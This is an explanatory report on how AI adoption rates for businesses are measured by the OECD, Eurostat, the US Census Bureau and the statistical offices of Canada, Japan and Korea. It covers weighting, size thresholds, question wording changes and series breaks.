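# How National Surveys and the OECD Measure Business Use of AI

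## What is an AI adoption rate, and where do the OECD's figures come from?

An AI adoption rate is the estimated percentage of businesses in a defined population that report using artificial intelligence in a defined period. National statistical offices produce most official rates. They ask a sample of firms about AI and scale the answers up to the whole business population. The question is usually part of an ICT usage survey, which covers how businesses use information and communication technology such as websites, cloud services and accounting software. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly high-income countries, gathers the national results into one database and publishes an average.

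Official rates differ widely, even for a single country and year. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, from the G7 group of large advanced economies (an SME is a small or medium-sized enterprise), gives 2024 rates from national sources of 19.75% in Germany, 18.4% in Japan, 9.9% in France and 6.1% in Canada. Canada's rate doubled to 12.2% in 2025. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025), a discussion paper for the G7, cites an analysis that puts Japan's 2024 rate at 1.9%. Both figures for Japan can be right because they count different things. The 1.9% covers only AI in core business functions, meaning the production of goods and services, while the 18.4% comes from a government survey about "IoT and AI systems or services" for collecting and analysing data, where IoT (the internet of things) means networked sensors and devices.

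### From answers to a percentage

A survey-based rate of this kind comes out of one formula:

adoption rate = 100 × Σ(wᵢyᵢ) / Σwᵢ

The sums run over the businesses that responded. For business i, yᵢ is 1 if it reports AI use and 0 if it does not, and the weight wᵢ is the number of businesses it represents. Suppose three firms respond: a small one without AI that represents 400 firms, a medium-sized one with AI that represents 80, and a large one with AI that represents 20. Two of the three respondents use AI, but the adoption rate is 100 × (80 + 20) / 500, or 20%.

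The arithmetic is the easy part. Ek and Montagnier (2021), in *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys*, a review for the OECD, warned that measuring AI involves choices that can influence the results, and urged policymakers to look at the assumptions behind any figure they use. The main choices are these:

- the population, meaning the industries and kinds of business that the survey covers;
- the statistical unit, which is either the enterprise (the whole firm) or the establishment (one site), so that a chain of 50 shops may count once or 50 times;
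- the size threshold, the smallest number of employees a business must have to fall within the survey;
- the definition of AI that respondents read, if they read one at all;
- the question, which may be a single yes-or-no or a list of technologies to tick;
- the reference period, the stretch of time the question refers to, such as the last two weeks or the last calendar year;
- the weights. If they count firms, the result is the ordinary adoption rate. If they count workers, it is an employment-weighted rate, in which large firms matter more.

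### The OECD's database and its two sources

The OECD takes its main figure from a database called ICT Access and Usage by Businesses, which holds 59 indicators, rather than surveying firms. According to the OECD's *Statistical Annex* (2024), the OECD uses the figures as Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes them for the 26 OECD members that belong to the European statistical system, and runs its own data collection for other countries. The database's description, OECD's *ICT Access And Usage By Businesses*, lists these other countries as Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Japan, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, each of which has its own file of notes on method. The database follows an OECD model survey, a questionnaire and set of definitions that the OECD recommends to national offices, which are free to depart from it.

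For several large economies, the database entry is older than the newest national figure and comes from a different kind of survey. The table shows the entries for the G7 countries as of July 2025, next to the more recent national sources that the OECD used elsewhere in the same G7 paper.

| Country | Source in the OECD database | Year | Latest national source | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use | 2023 | Canadian Survey on Business Conditions | 2025 |
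| France, Germany, Italy | Eurostat's ICT usage survey | 2024 | the same | 2024 |
| Japan | National Innovation Survey | 2021 | Communications Usage Trend Survey | 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Eurostat's ICT usage survey | 2020 | Business Insights and Conditions Survey | 2025 |
| United States | Annual Business Survey (ABS) | 2021 | Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | 2025 |

The British figure dates from 2020, the year the country left the EU. The American one dates from 2021, although the US Census Bureau has a newer survey, the BTOS, with results every two weeks. The OECD's chart of its members for "2024 or latest available year" therefore compares an American figure from before ChatGPT's release with a German one from well after it. The OECD prints the years under the chart and advises caution.

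The OECD says its average is unweighted, so Estonia's adoption rate counts as much as Germany's. The set of countries in the average also changes from year to year.

The OECD's 2024 average almost certainly excludes the United States. In July 2025, the latest American figure in the database was for 2021. Australia, Canada, Colombia, Israel, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had no 2024 figures either, so the countries in the average are overwhelmingly European. For 2025, the OECD specifies only that the average covers countries "where data are available". The United States is missing from that average too, unless a newer American figure has since been added to the database.

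Its absence changes the OECD average less than one might guess, but it matters a great deal to what the average means. If 27 countries average 14% and a country at 7% joins them, the unweighted average falls to 13.75%, however many businesses the new country has. The OECD average is closer to the rate in a typical European country than to the share of firms in the rich world that use AI, although its name suggests the latter.

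### Eurostat's AI questions

Eurostat supplies most of the data behind the OECD average, so its questionnaire largely determines what "using AI" means in that figure. According to Ek and Montagnier, Eurostat spread its AI questions across sections on big data, robotics and other topics in its 2020 survey because it found the proposed definitions of AI too complicated. It added a separate AI section in 2021.

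National statistics offices run the survey in their own countries, and the published rates cover enterprises with 10 or more employees. Ireland's version, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), shows how the AI section works.

A firm reaches the section only if it has internet access and at least one person employed. The respondent then reads a definition. AI means systems that use technologies such as text mining, computer vision, speech recognition or machine learning to gather, use or produce data, for instance to make predictions or decisions, "with varying levels of autonomy". Examples follow, from chatbots and generative AI (systems that create content) to warehouse robots. After that comes the question that produces the adoption rate: does the enterprise use any of the following? The respondent ticks every technology that applies:

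1. analysis of written language;
2. conversion of speech into machine-readable form;
3. generation of written language, speech or programming code;
4. generation of pictures, video or sound;
5. identification of objects or people in images;
6. machine learning for data analysis;
7. automation of workflows, or help with decisions;
8. physical movement of machines through autonomous decisions, as in self-driving vehicles and drones.

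In the formula, yᵢ is 1 if business i ticks at least one of the eight boxes, so a business that ticks all eight counts the same as a business that ticks one. Only businesses that use AI get the remaining questions, which cover seven purposes (marketing or sales, production, administration, logistics, ICT security, finance, and research or innovation), how the firm acquired the software, and whether anyone modified it. These answers don't affect the adoption rate.

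The list had seven entries in both 2021 and 2024, and has since gained one on pictures, video and sound, now the fourth entry. The addition can only raise the measured rate, because a firm that uses nothing but an image generator now has an obvious box to tick. Probably few firms are in that position, since most that generate pictures with AI will also generate text, but the longer list may account for a small part of the recent growth. The definition still opens with the same words as the one Ek and Montagnier reprinted in 2021, before ordinary offices used chatbots.

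A business counts as using AI however little it uses it. The Irish form has no question on how many employees use AI, or how often. The AI question is in the present tense and has no fixed reference period, while the questions on online sales in the same form refer to the calendar year 2025. Free tools count, since the question on acquisition covers software used "free of charge or for a fee" and gives ChatGPT as an example.

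It is less clear whether AI features inside other software count. The form's cloud computing section has a box for paid services that generate text, images or code, with an instruction to disregard AI features embedded in other software, but the AI section has no such instruction. A firm whose only AI is a writing assistant inside its word processor could therefore correctly leave the cloud box empty and tick a box in the AI section, and whether it does will depend on who fills in the form. The people who run these surveys know about the problem. The International Telecommunication Union's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage*, a set of slides for a symposium, lists deciding what counts as AI among the main challenges, along with capturing new developments without losing the ability to measure use over time.

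### What the OECD has found

The OECD's average AI adoption rate rose from 5.6% of firms in 2020 to 8.7% in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025.

The OECD describes the latest growth in the adoption rate, 42.4% in a year, as a moderation compared with earlier years. Percentage growth did slow, from more than 60% the year before, but the rise in percentage points was slightly larger, at 6.0 points compared with 5.5. Because the group of countries behind the averages changes, a half-point difference is too small to support a conclusion either way.

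In 2025, 52.0% of large firms (250 or more employees) used AI, compared with 17.4% of small ones (10 to 49). The overall rate stays close to the small firms' rate because most firms are small. In the OECD's figures for 2024, the rates were 11.9% for small firms, 20.4% for medium-sized ones and 40% for large ones. If 83 of every 100 firms were small, 14 medium-sized and 3 large (an invented but plausible mix), the overall rate would be 13.9%, almost exactly the published average. The three large firms would contribute only 1.2 percentage points of that, however many people they employed.

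Industry matters nearly as much. In 2025 the rate was 57.3% among ICT firms and 36.8% in professional and scientific services. In Sweden's ICT sector it reached 87.9%, which leaves little room for growth. In percentage terms, the rate grew fastest in industries that had lagged, such as accommodation and food services (up 62.5%) and construction (up 59.1%), where fewer than 8% of firms had used AI in 2024.

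The OECD's Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026, published in November 2026, gives the same 2025 averages, rounded to 20% for all firms and 52% for large firms, according to *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026). The Outlook projects that by the end of the decade the rate among large firms could be nearly 80% higher than the average for all firms, and the OECD presents this as a divide that will persist without targeted support. The divide may persist, but the projection implies that the relative gap will halve, because the large firms' rate was already about 160% higher than the average in 2025. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) notes that the Outlook also found slower growth in 2025 in several sectors, including retail and information and communication.

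These figures go out of date fast. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), published on 26 November, within weeks of the Outlook, puts the national rate at 55% in spring 2026. That is up 17 percentage points in a year, which implies about 38% in 2025. Among enterprises with at least 100 employees, the rate was 83%. Finland was already one of the leaders, with Denmark and Sweden, so its increase is a poor guide to the size of the rise elsewhere. But anyone who took Finland's 2025 rate as the current one in late 2026 was off by 17 points, nearly three times the rise in the OECD average between 2024 and 2025.

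### The OECD's own surveys

The OECD does survey firms directly for other purposes, and the results are easy to confuse with the main series. It surveyed employers and workers in 14 countries about jobs and hiring for *The employment impact of AI*, a brief from December 2026. Another survey, D4SME (Digital for SMEs), covers the use of digital tools in small and medium-sized firms. Its 2026 edition, published that year as *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, includes over 2,000 firms in 12 countries.

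In the D4SME survey, 61% of firms used AI, compared with 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized firms in the OECD's database. Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs* reports the same contrast. Some of the gap may be real growth between the two surveys, but most of it probably arises because the D4SME survey finds its respondents through online platforms. Firms on these platforms are already more digital than typical small firms, and therefore more likely to use AI. The OECD calls the sample non-representative. The survey has a yᵢ for every respondent but no sound wᵢ, because nobody knows how many other businesses each firm represents. The 61% therefore describes only the firms that answered and is not an adoption rate for small and medium-sized businesses in the 12 countries.

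## How does the US Census Bureau measure business AI use?

The US Census Bureau has no survey devoted to business technology, so it adds AI questions to surveys it runs for other purposes. This lets researchers relate AI use to a firm's owners, finances and patents. In their review of the Bureau's work, *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this approach also makes consistency harder, because definitions and samples vary between surveys. Since 2018 the Bureau has asked about AI in several ways, and one change of wording shifted the measured national rate of AI use about as much as a year of real growth.

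### 2018: a list of technologies

The Bureau first asked about AI across the whole economy in the 2018 Annual Business Survey (ABS). It sent the form to about 850,000 firms with employees, in every private industry except farming, and asked about 2017. The statistical unit was the enterprise. The law requires firms to respond, and 68.7% did.

*Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results. Respondents saw a list of technologies, from touchscreens to machine learning, and marked how much they used each one in producing goods or services: not at all, less than 5%, 5% to 25%, or more than 25%. They could also mark "testing" or "don't know". The question did not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and the researchers then counted five of the technologies as AI: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing,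 voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Eurostat's respondents also tick a list, but they read a definition of AI first.

Few firms used any of these technologies. Machine learning was used by 2.9% of firms and tested by another 0.7%, while automated guided vehicles were used by 0.8%. Touchscreens, which did not count as AI, were used by 6.1%. The combined rate for the five AI technologies was 6.6%, or 4.5% without imputation (filling in missing answers with estimates). About 45,000 firms had skipped the technology questions, and between 40,000 and 105,000 answered "don't know", depending on the item. The researchers estimated these firms' probability of use from their size, industry, age, pay, location and answers about data and cloud computing. These estimates account for the entire 2.1-point difference between the two rates. The correction was reasonable, since the firms that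 skipped the questions were disproportionately large, but its size shows that the 6.6% figure is uncertain.

The rate of AI use rose steeply with firm size, from 5.3% in the smallest group to 62.5% among firms with 10,000 or more employees (these figures include testing). Most AI users had already adopted simpler technologies. Nearly all firms with an advanced technology also bought cloud services. Most machine learning adopters had several kinds of data in digital form, and they usually ran three or more functions in the cloud. This fits the AI of 2017, which needed a firm's own data and a lot of computing power.

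Some respondents misread the list of technologies. The Bureau normally puts new questions through two rounds of cognitive testing, but it added these late and gave them only one. "Automated storage and retrieval systems" meant warehouse machinery, yet publishers reported the highest use, apparently because they took it to mean data storage. Zolas and colleagues dropped the item. They kept machine learning, although reported use was highest among makers of metalworking machinery (12.3%) and nearly as high among machine shops (11.6%). They suspected that the word "machine" had confused some respondents, though algorithms built into production equipment could also explain the result.

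### 2019: AI by name

A year later the Bureau asked about AI by name and defined it as "a branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent". Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers from a sample of over 300,000 firms in *Automation and the Workforce*. A firm could answer that it had not used AI, had only tested it, or had made low, moderate or high use of it at some time in 2016–2018. Only 3.2% had used it.

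That is about half the 2018 survey's rate, although the longer reference period should have raised it, since a firm that used AI in 2017 also used it during 2016–2018. The drop reflects changes in the question and in the treatment of missing answers, rather than a collapse in AI use. A firm with voice recognition on its telephone line would have ticked a box in 2018, but a year later its respondent may not have thought of the system as AI. The respondent would sometimes have been right, since early voice recognition often ran on fixed rules.

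Firms that used AI employed 12.6% of workers. This rate is weighted by employment, so a firm with 5,000 workers counts a thousand times as much as a firm with five. It is an upper limit on the share of workers who use AI themselves, because all of a company's workers are counted even if it has only one AI system in one warehouse.

The Bureau repeated the 2019 questions in the 2023 ABS. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag puts the rate of AI use at about 6%, including firms that were only testing it. The answers covered 2020–2022 and came out in autumn 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release.

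The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on the definition, even among the same respondents. In 2021 the Bureau used its Management and Organizational Practices Survey to ask a sample of about 30,000 manufacturing plants about AI. According to Dinlersoz and colleagues, 23% of plants used AI in some form, but only 13% did under a narrower definition similar to the one in the ABS.

### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

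Because the ABS was too slow to track generative AI, the Bureau added two AI questions to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) in September 2023. It asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks and whether they expected to do so in the next six months. It gave a few examples of AI, such as virtual agents and machine learning, but no definition.

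The BTOS covers all employers outside farming, including those with one to four employees, which Eurostat's published rates exclude. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample is about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000. Each panel responds every 12 weeks for a year, and the Bureau publishes results every two weeks. Consecutive results therefore come from different firms, and small changes between them mean little. Analysts usually average four or six results.

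The survey's speed comes with a lower response rate. Participation is voluntary, and Goldschlag gives a rate of 10% to 15%, compared with 68.7% for the 2018 ABS. Weighting can correct for too few replies from restaurants or large firms, but not for AI users being more or less likely to reply than otherwise similar firms.

The BTOS also keeps "don't know" answers in the denominator, where they have the same effect as "no", while the ABS studies exclude or impute them. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, found that 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents answered "don't know" in late 2025, when the measured rate of AI use was about 18%. Excluding these answers would have raised the rate to about 20%.

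The question about the next six months has worked fairly well as a forecast. In the winter of 2025–2026, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Between May and July 2026, 19.5% to 21.8% were using it.

### The new wording of November 2025

On 17 November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording of its AI question from "in producing goods or services" to "in any of its business functions". The earlier, narrower wording was meant to capture significant use of AI and, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails. But generative AI spread largely through office work. A builder that used a chatbot every day to write bids could correctly answer "no" to the old question, because it wasn't using AI to do the building work.

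The Bureau was also preparing extra questions about AI in functions outside production and in workers' tasks. It planned cognitive interviews to check whether these questions measured what they should and whether respondents had the information to answer them. At that stage it intended to keep the old wording of the core question, which asked only about production. The new wording made the core question consistent with the broader scope of the extra questions.

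The measured rate of AI use jumped from about 10% under the old wording to 17.3% under the new one. Very little of this increase was growth in AI use, since the old rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, it would have gained about 0.6 points in the eight weeks between the last reading under the old wording and the first under the new one. The sampling methods and weighting stayed the same, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

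The differences across industries also suggest that the new wording raised the rate. Allen found that the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing, which implies a move from about 5% to 12%, but by only 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. The old question already covered writing and analysis at a consultancy, because they are the service it sells, but only the new question covers them at a factory. Under the old wording, the smallest and largest firms had the highest rates, but under the new wording the smallest firms lost most of their lead over slightly larger ones, perhaps because larger firms have more departments in which somebody might use AI.

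The two sets of answers measure different things, so their rates form two separate series. The Bureau's broader wording was a sound choice because it is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a business uses AI, and because respondents no longer have to decide whether bookkeeping is part of producing a service such as a haircut.

When the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use, it lost a continuous record of the two years in which generative AI entered ordinary businesses. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart of the old series that appeared to show AI use falling among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later. The rate for firms with 250 or more employees was about 12% in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026, but the question had changed in between, so the later figure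 can't show whether the decline was real. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones, because the size of the jump differed so much between industries.

The Bureau could have avoided much of this by giving half of each panel the old question for 12 weeks. A pause in government operations also cancelled three collection periods just before the switch, so there is a gap between the two series.

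### The AI supplement

The extra questions ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, long enough to reach all six panels once. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The employment-weighted rate was 1.8 times the share of firms, compared with nearly four times in the 2019 ABS. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view of Dinlersoz and colleagues that newer AI suits small firms better than the systems of 2017 did, because those needed a lot of data.

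The BTOS's employment-weighted rate of 32% also helps to explain a gap between American surveys. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked about 1,000 executives about AI and found an employment-weighted rate of 78%. Allen thought the biggest reason for such gaps was probably that the surveys sample and count firms of different sizes in different proportions. But weighting the BTOS by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. Most of the rest must have other causes. The Atlanta question listed seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and executives may know more than the employee who fills in a Census form, or feel more pressure to report AI use. Goldschlag notes that the rate differs only modestly between types of BTOS respondent, from owners to administrative staff, which is evidence against executives simply knowing more.

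The supplement listed 15 business functions. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. The ordinary adoption rate does not measure how widely each firm uses AI, and most of these firms (57%) used it in three functions or fewer.

A separate question covered employees' use of AI for tasks such as writing emails or summarising documents. 23% of firms answered yes (41% when weighted by employment), compared with the 18% that used AI in a business function. This question covered six months, and the 18% appears to come from the two-week core question, so the longer period may explain part of the difference. But Bonney and colleagues also found firms that reported no AI use even though their workers used it. Even the broader core question therefore misses some use, probably where employees have started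 using AI without a management decision.

Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help workers with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Only 2% reported that AI had reduced their employment.

### From 17% to 25% in a year

From December 2025 to May 2026, the national rate stayed between 17% and 20%. The increase over those months was statistically significant among firms with at least 20 employees but not among smaller ones. Growth then picked up. The table gives selected values. Those from November 2025 on come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

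| Wording of the question | End of reference period | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| | February 2024 | 5.4% |
| | September 2025 | about 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| | 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| | 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
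| | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The rate rose by 7.3 percentage points in the 11 months to early October 2026. By then, in Willison's six-survey averages, it was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees. It was slightly higher among firms with one to four employees (23.3%) than among those with five to nine (21.1%).

The last two rows follow a second change of wording. Since 19 October 2026, the question has been about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because of Executive Order 14434. The Bureau also replaced the examples "machine learning" and "natural language processing" with uses such as data analysis, marketing and customer service.

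The effect of the new wording looks small so far. The rate fell by 0.4 percentage points and then rose by 0.8, and it had moved by more than that between earlier surveys whose wording didn't change. But the two changes in wording could offset each other. An unfamiliar, grander term may discourage a firm that only uses a chatbot from answering "yes", while everyday examples may remind it to do so. Two survey results aren't enough to separate these effects, so Kent Applied is right to draw a break in its chart.

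### Proposals for better measurement

Goldschlag, who worked on the ABS questions at the Census Bureau, published eleven proposals in June 2026 through the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The proposal most relevant to adoption rates is to include AI questions in the ABS every year, keeping a core set of questions unchanged, and to run the BTOS supplement annually. The government could then check results from the faster, voluntary BTOS against a yearly figure from the large, compulsory ABS, although ABS results take about two years to appear.

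Other proposals would add data that does not depend on one person answering for a whole company. Goldschlag wants the government to ask workers directly about AI use, through the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. Another proposal is for AI companies to share customer data with statistical agencies, which could match the buyers to the Bureau's confidential business records. The customer data would not depend on how respondents understand "AI", but it would miss free tools and probably much of the AI inside other software.

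Most of the remaining proposals concern AI's effects on jobs, such as linking firms' answers to payroll records, adding occupations to those records, and asking employers how many hires and layoffs AI has caused. None of the eleven proposals would commit the Bureau to running the old and new wordings side by side when it changes a question, although that would protect against another break in the data with little effort.

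## Why do the rates differ between countries?

Ek and Montagnier compared the official AI adoption rates available in 2021. Japan's was about seven times Korea's, and France's was nearly twice Denmark's. The figures date from 2017 to 2019 and no longer describe any of these countries. But the review also broke them down by firm size, which makes it possible to see what differences remain between countries when firms of similar size are compared.

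| Country and year | Businesses covered | All | 100–249 employees | 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | Firms with 20 or more employees | 4.0% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| Denmark, 2019 | Firms with 10 or more | 6.0% | 12.1% | 23.5% |
| France, 2018 | Firms with 10 or more | 11.4% | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Japan, 2017 | Firms with 100 or more | 14.1% | 14.2% (100–299) | 13.6% (300 or more) |
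| Korea, 2017 | Establishments with 10 or more | 1.5% | – | 5.4% |
| Korea, 2018 | Establishments with 10 or more | 2.1% | – | 13.9% |

Japan ranks first because its survey leaves out firms with fewer than 100 employees. These firms are the large majority in most countries and, in this table, the least likely to use AI. With the same threshold, France's rate would have been between 14.3% and 20.7%, above Japan's. Canada's rates are well below France's in both size classes, so its low total must have another explanation.

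Besides differences in survey questions and definitions, Ek and Montagnier pointed to the spread of related technologies such as cloud computing, but they did not estimate how much each cause contributes. Newer data allow some rough estimates, which are easier to follow after a description of how the national surveys work.

### Canada: three surveys and a cancellation

Canada's 4.0% came from the 2017 Survey of Innovation and Business Strategy. Businesses with at least 20 employees marked which emerging technologies they had used during the calendar year, on a list that included AI, nanotechnology and blockchain. The form included examples to explain blockchain but no explanation of AI.

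Statistics Canada has also run the Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use every two years since 2019. It is the country's ICT usage survey and the source of Canada's entry in the OECD's database. The 2019 form defined AI and listed technologies such as machine learning, virtual agents and face recognition. The form excluded search engines and personal virtual assistants, so a business that used only Siri, for example, did not count as using AI.

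Statistics Canada's *Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, 2023* (2024) found that 7% of enterprises with five or more employees used AI in 2023, up from 4% in 2021. The rate was 26% among large businesses and 6% among small ones. The 2023 form was the first to use the term "generative AI", and 73% of the businesses with AI said they used generative AI. Some of the rise since 2021 may therefore come from respondents who recognised ChatGPT on the form's list, although the arrival of ChatGPT itself must also have contributed.

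The much higher recent figures come from Statistics Canada's quarterly Canadian Survey on Business Conditions (CSBC), which samples establishments, including those with only one employee. Each spring since 2024, Statistics Canada has used the CSBC to ask whether the business used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the last 12 months. The rate was 6.1% in 2024, 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). About 44% of the sampled businesses responded in 2026, compared with 61% for the 2023 digital technology survey.

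Statistics Canada's *Which Canadian businesses are using generative artificial intelligence and why?* (2024) reports that 9.3% of businesses in the CSBC used generative AI in the first quarter of 2024. In the next quarter's CSBC, only 6.1% had used AI of any kind in "producing goods or delivering services" during the previous 12 months. If both questions covered the same uses, the second figure should be at least as large, because AI of any kind includes generative AI. Different businesses answered in the two quarters, but the more likely explanation is that the quoted wording leaves out much office work, as the old BTOS wording did.

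The answer options also affect the rates. In December 2025 the Bank of Canada asked business leaders nearly the same question, but let them say how much AI their firm used. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026) reports that 8% of 314 firms made significant use of AI, 21% made moderate use, and 29% used it very infrequently or only in experiments and pilots. The total is 58%, about three times the CSBC's 2026 rate. Half of these AI users reported only light or experimental use, and some of them would probably have answered "no" to a yes-or-no question.

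The Bank's sample also underrepresents firms with fewer than 20 employees, which make up 41% of it but about 91% of all Canadian firms. But these small firms reported moderate or significant use about as often as larger ones, so firm size probably explains little of the gap. Chawla and Arnburg put the range of Canadian estimates at about 15% to over 90%, with a KPMG survey at the top. The 15% appears to be the share of CSBC businesses that planned to use AI, since 12.2% were already using it in 2025.

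Statistics Canada has discontinued the CSBC because of federal budget cuts, according to Gruske's *StatCan releases final survey on Canadian businesses*. Imagine Canada, a charity umbrella group, objected in a letter to the industry minister, *Cancellation of the Canadian Survey of Business Conditions* (2026), that businesses and nonprofits relied on the survey for timely local data. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that 52.7% of businesses in the last edition had no plans to use AI.

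Statistics Canada will publish new business figures from 2027 through a programme called TechStat. These figures will almost certainly start a new series. The CSBC has ended, so Statistics Canada has no later edition in which to ask the old question alongside the new ones. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of any change from the 2026 rate of 19.2% is real.

### Japan: AI paired with networked sensors

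Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asks companies about AI in its Communications Usage Trend Survey. The 2017 form described AI as something that learns, infers, recognises and judges through data analysis, and it covered AI and the internet of things in a single grid. The rows gave the status of AI (introduced, under consideration, or neither), the columns gave the same for the internet of things, and each company circled one of the nine cells. This let the ministry count companies with AI separately from companies that only had networked sensors.

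A simpler version of the question asks whether the company has introduced "systems and services such as IoT and AI" to collect or analyse digital data. Ek and Montagnier note that the 2018 results did not distinguish between the two technologies, and the 18.4% for 2024 also covers both. This is probably a series break, so the rise from 14.1% in 2017 to 18.4% in 2024 does not measure how far AI spread.

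Asking about AI and networked devices together could push the rate in either direction. A cold store with networked thermometers and no AI can answer "yes". But an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters may answer "no", because the question sounds as if it is about sensors and data systems. That might help explain why Japan's rate rose only from 16.9% to 18.4% between 2023 and 2024 in the G7's figures, while Germany's rose from 11.6% to 19.8%.

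The threshold also makes Japan look closer to Germany than it is. Assuming the ministry still excludes firms with fewer than 100 employees, its 18.4% is better compared with AI use among larger German firms, which was 28.2% for medium-sized firms and 48.2% for large ones.

### Korea: establishments and voice assistants

Korea's figures come from a survey on the information society by the Ministry of Science and ICT and the National Information Society Agency, which counts establishments rather than enterprises. For example, a bank might have a head office and 20 branches, each with at least 10 employees, and use AI at the head office to detect fraud. A survey of enterprises would count the bank as one business that uses AI. A survey of establishments would count it as 21 businesses, and anywhere from one to all 21 might report using AI, depending on whether branch managers know about the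 system and consider it theirs. Counting establishments can therefore raise or lower the rate, and the Korean totals alone don't show which happened.

Korea's definition mentioned reasoning, perception and the understanding of language, but all its examples were voice assistants, such as Samsung's Bixby, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Canada's digital technology survey excluded these products. Korea had the lowest rate in the review, even though its definition, taken literally, should have produced a high one because so many people had an assistant on their phone. One possible reason is that respondents treated the examples as the definition. Statistics Sweden found in interviews that people outside IT tended to do this. A manager whose factory used AI in its inspection cameras would then have seen nothing similar on the form.

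The results for large Korean establishments look unstable. The rate among those with at least 250 employees rose from 5.4% to 13.9% in a year, although the AI questions stayed the same. In 2017, medium-sized establishments had a lower rate (1.1%) than small ones (1.5%). AI use may have grown quickly in large establishments, but swings like these are also typical of small samples. Both years predate ChatGPT, so the rates don't show how common AI use is in Korea today. A newer Korean rate would be comparable with these only if the survey still counted establishments and used similar examples.

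### How much the size threshold matters

A worked example shows how a size threshold alone can change a country's rate. In this example, as before, 83% of a country's firms with 10 or more employees are small, 14% are medium-sized (50 to 249) and 3% are large. Canada's mix is similar, at 80%, 17% and 3%, although its digital technology survey starts at five employees and defines the size groups differently. Each group in the example uses AI at its average OECD rate for 2025, which is 17.4% for small firms, about 30% for medium-sized firms and 52% for large firms.

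| Businesses covered | Calculation | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more employees | 0.83 × 17.4 + 0.14 × 30 + 0.03 × 52 | 20.2% |
| 50 or more employees | (0.14 × 30 + 0.03 × 52) / 0.17 | 33.9% |
| 1 or more employees, if 12% of the smallest use AI | (4 × 12 + 20.2) / 5 | 13.6% |
| 1 or more employees, if 20% of the smallest use AI | (4 × 20 + 20.2) / 5 | 20.0% |

The last two rows add four firms with fewer than 10 employees for every larger firm. The same economy can therefore have a rate of 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.9%, even if no firm changes what it does.

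A high threshold reliably raises the rate, because large firms use AI more in almost every survey. The effect of a low threshold depends on how much the smallest firms use AI, and the 12% in the example looks too low for North America. In Canada's 2026 results, 19.9% of businesses with one to four employees used AI, compared with 19.2% of all businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that excluding firms with fewer than 10 employees makes no major difference to the BTOS rate in the United States. The inclusion of very small businesses is therefore not a good explanation for the low American and Canadian rates.

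### How much the question matters

Surveys of workers found more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms found less. To explain this contradiction, economists at the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's 12 regional banks, compared the BTOS with Eurostat's ICT usage survey, which covers 32 countries. The old BTOS question covered only the use of AI in production, while Eurostat's list of technologies covers any use.

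Because Eurostat also asked firms what they used AI for, the economists could work out how many European firms would have said yes to a question about production alone. About 21% of the EU firms with AI used it in production processes, compared with 35% in marketing or sales. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it in production. By the production measure, about 7% of US firms used AI in early 2025, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States.

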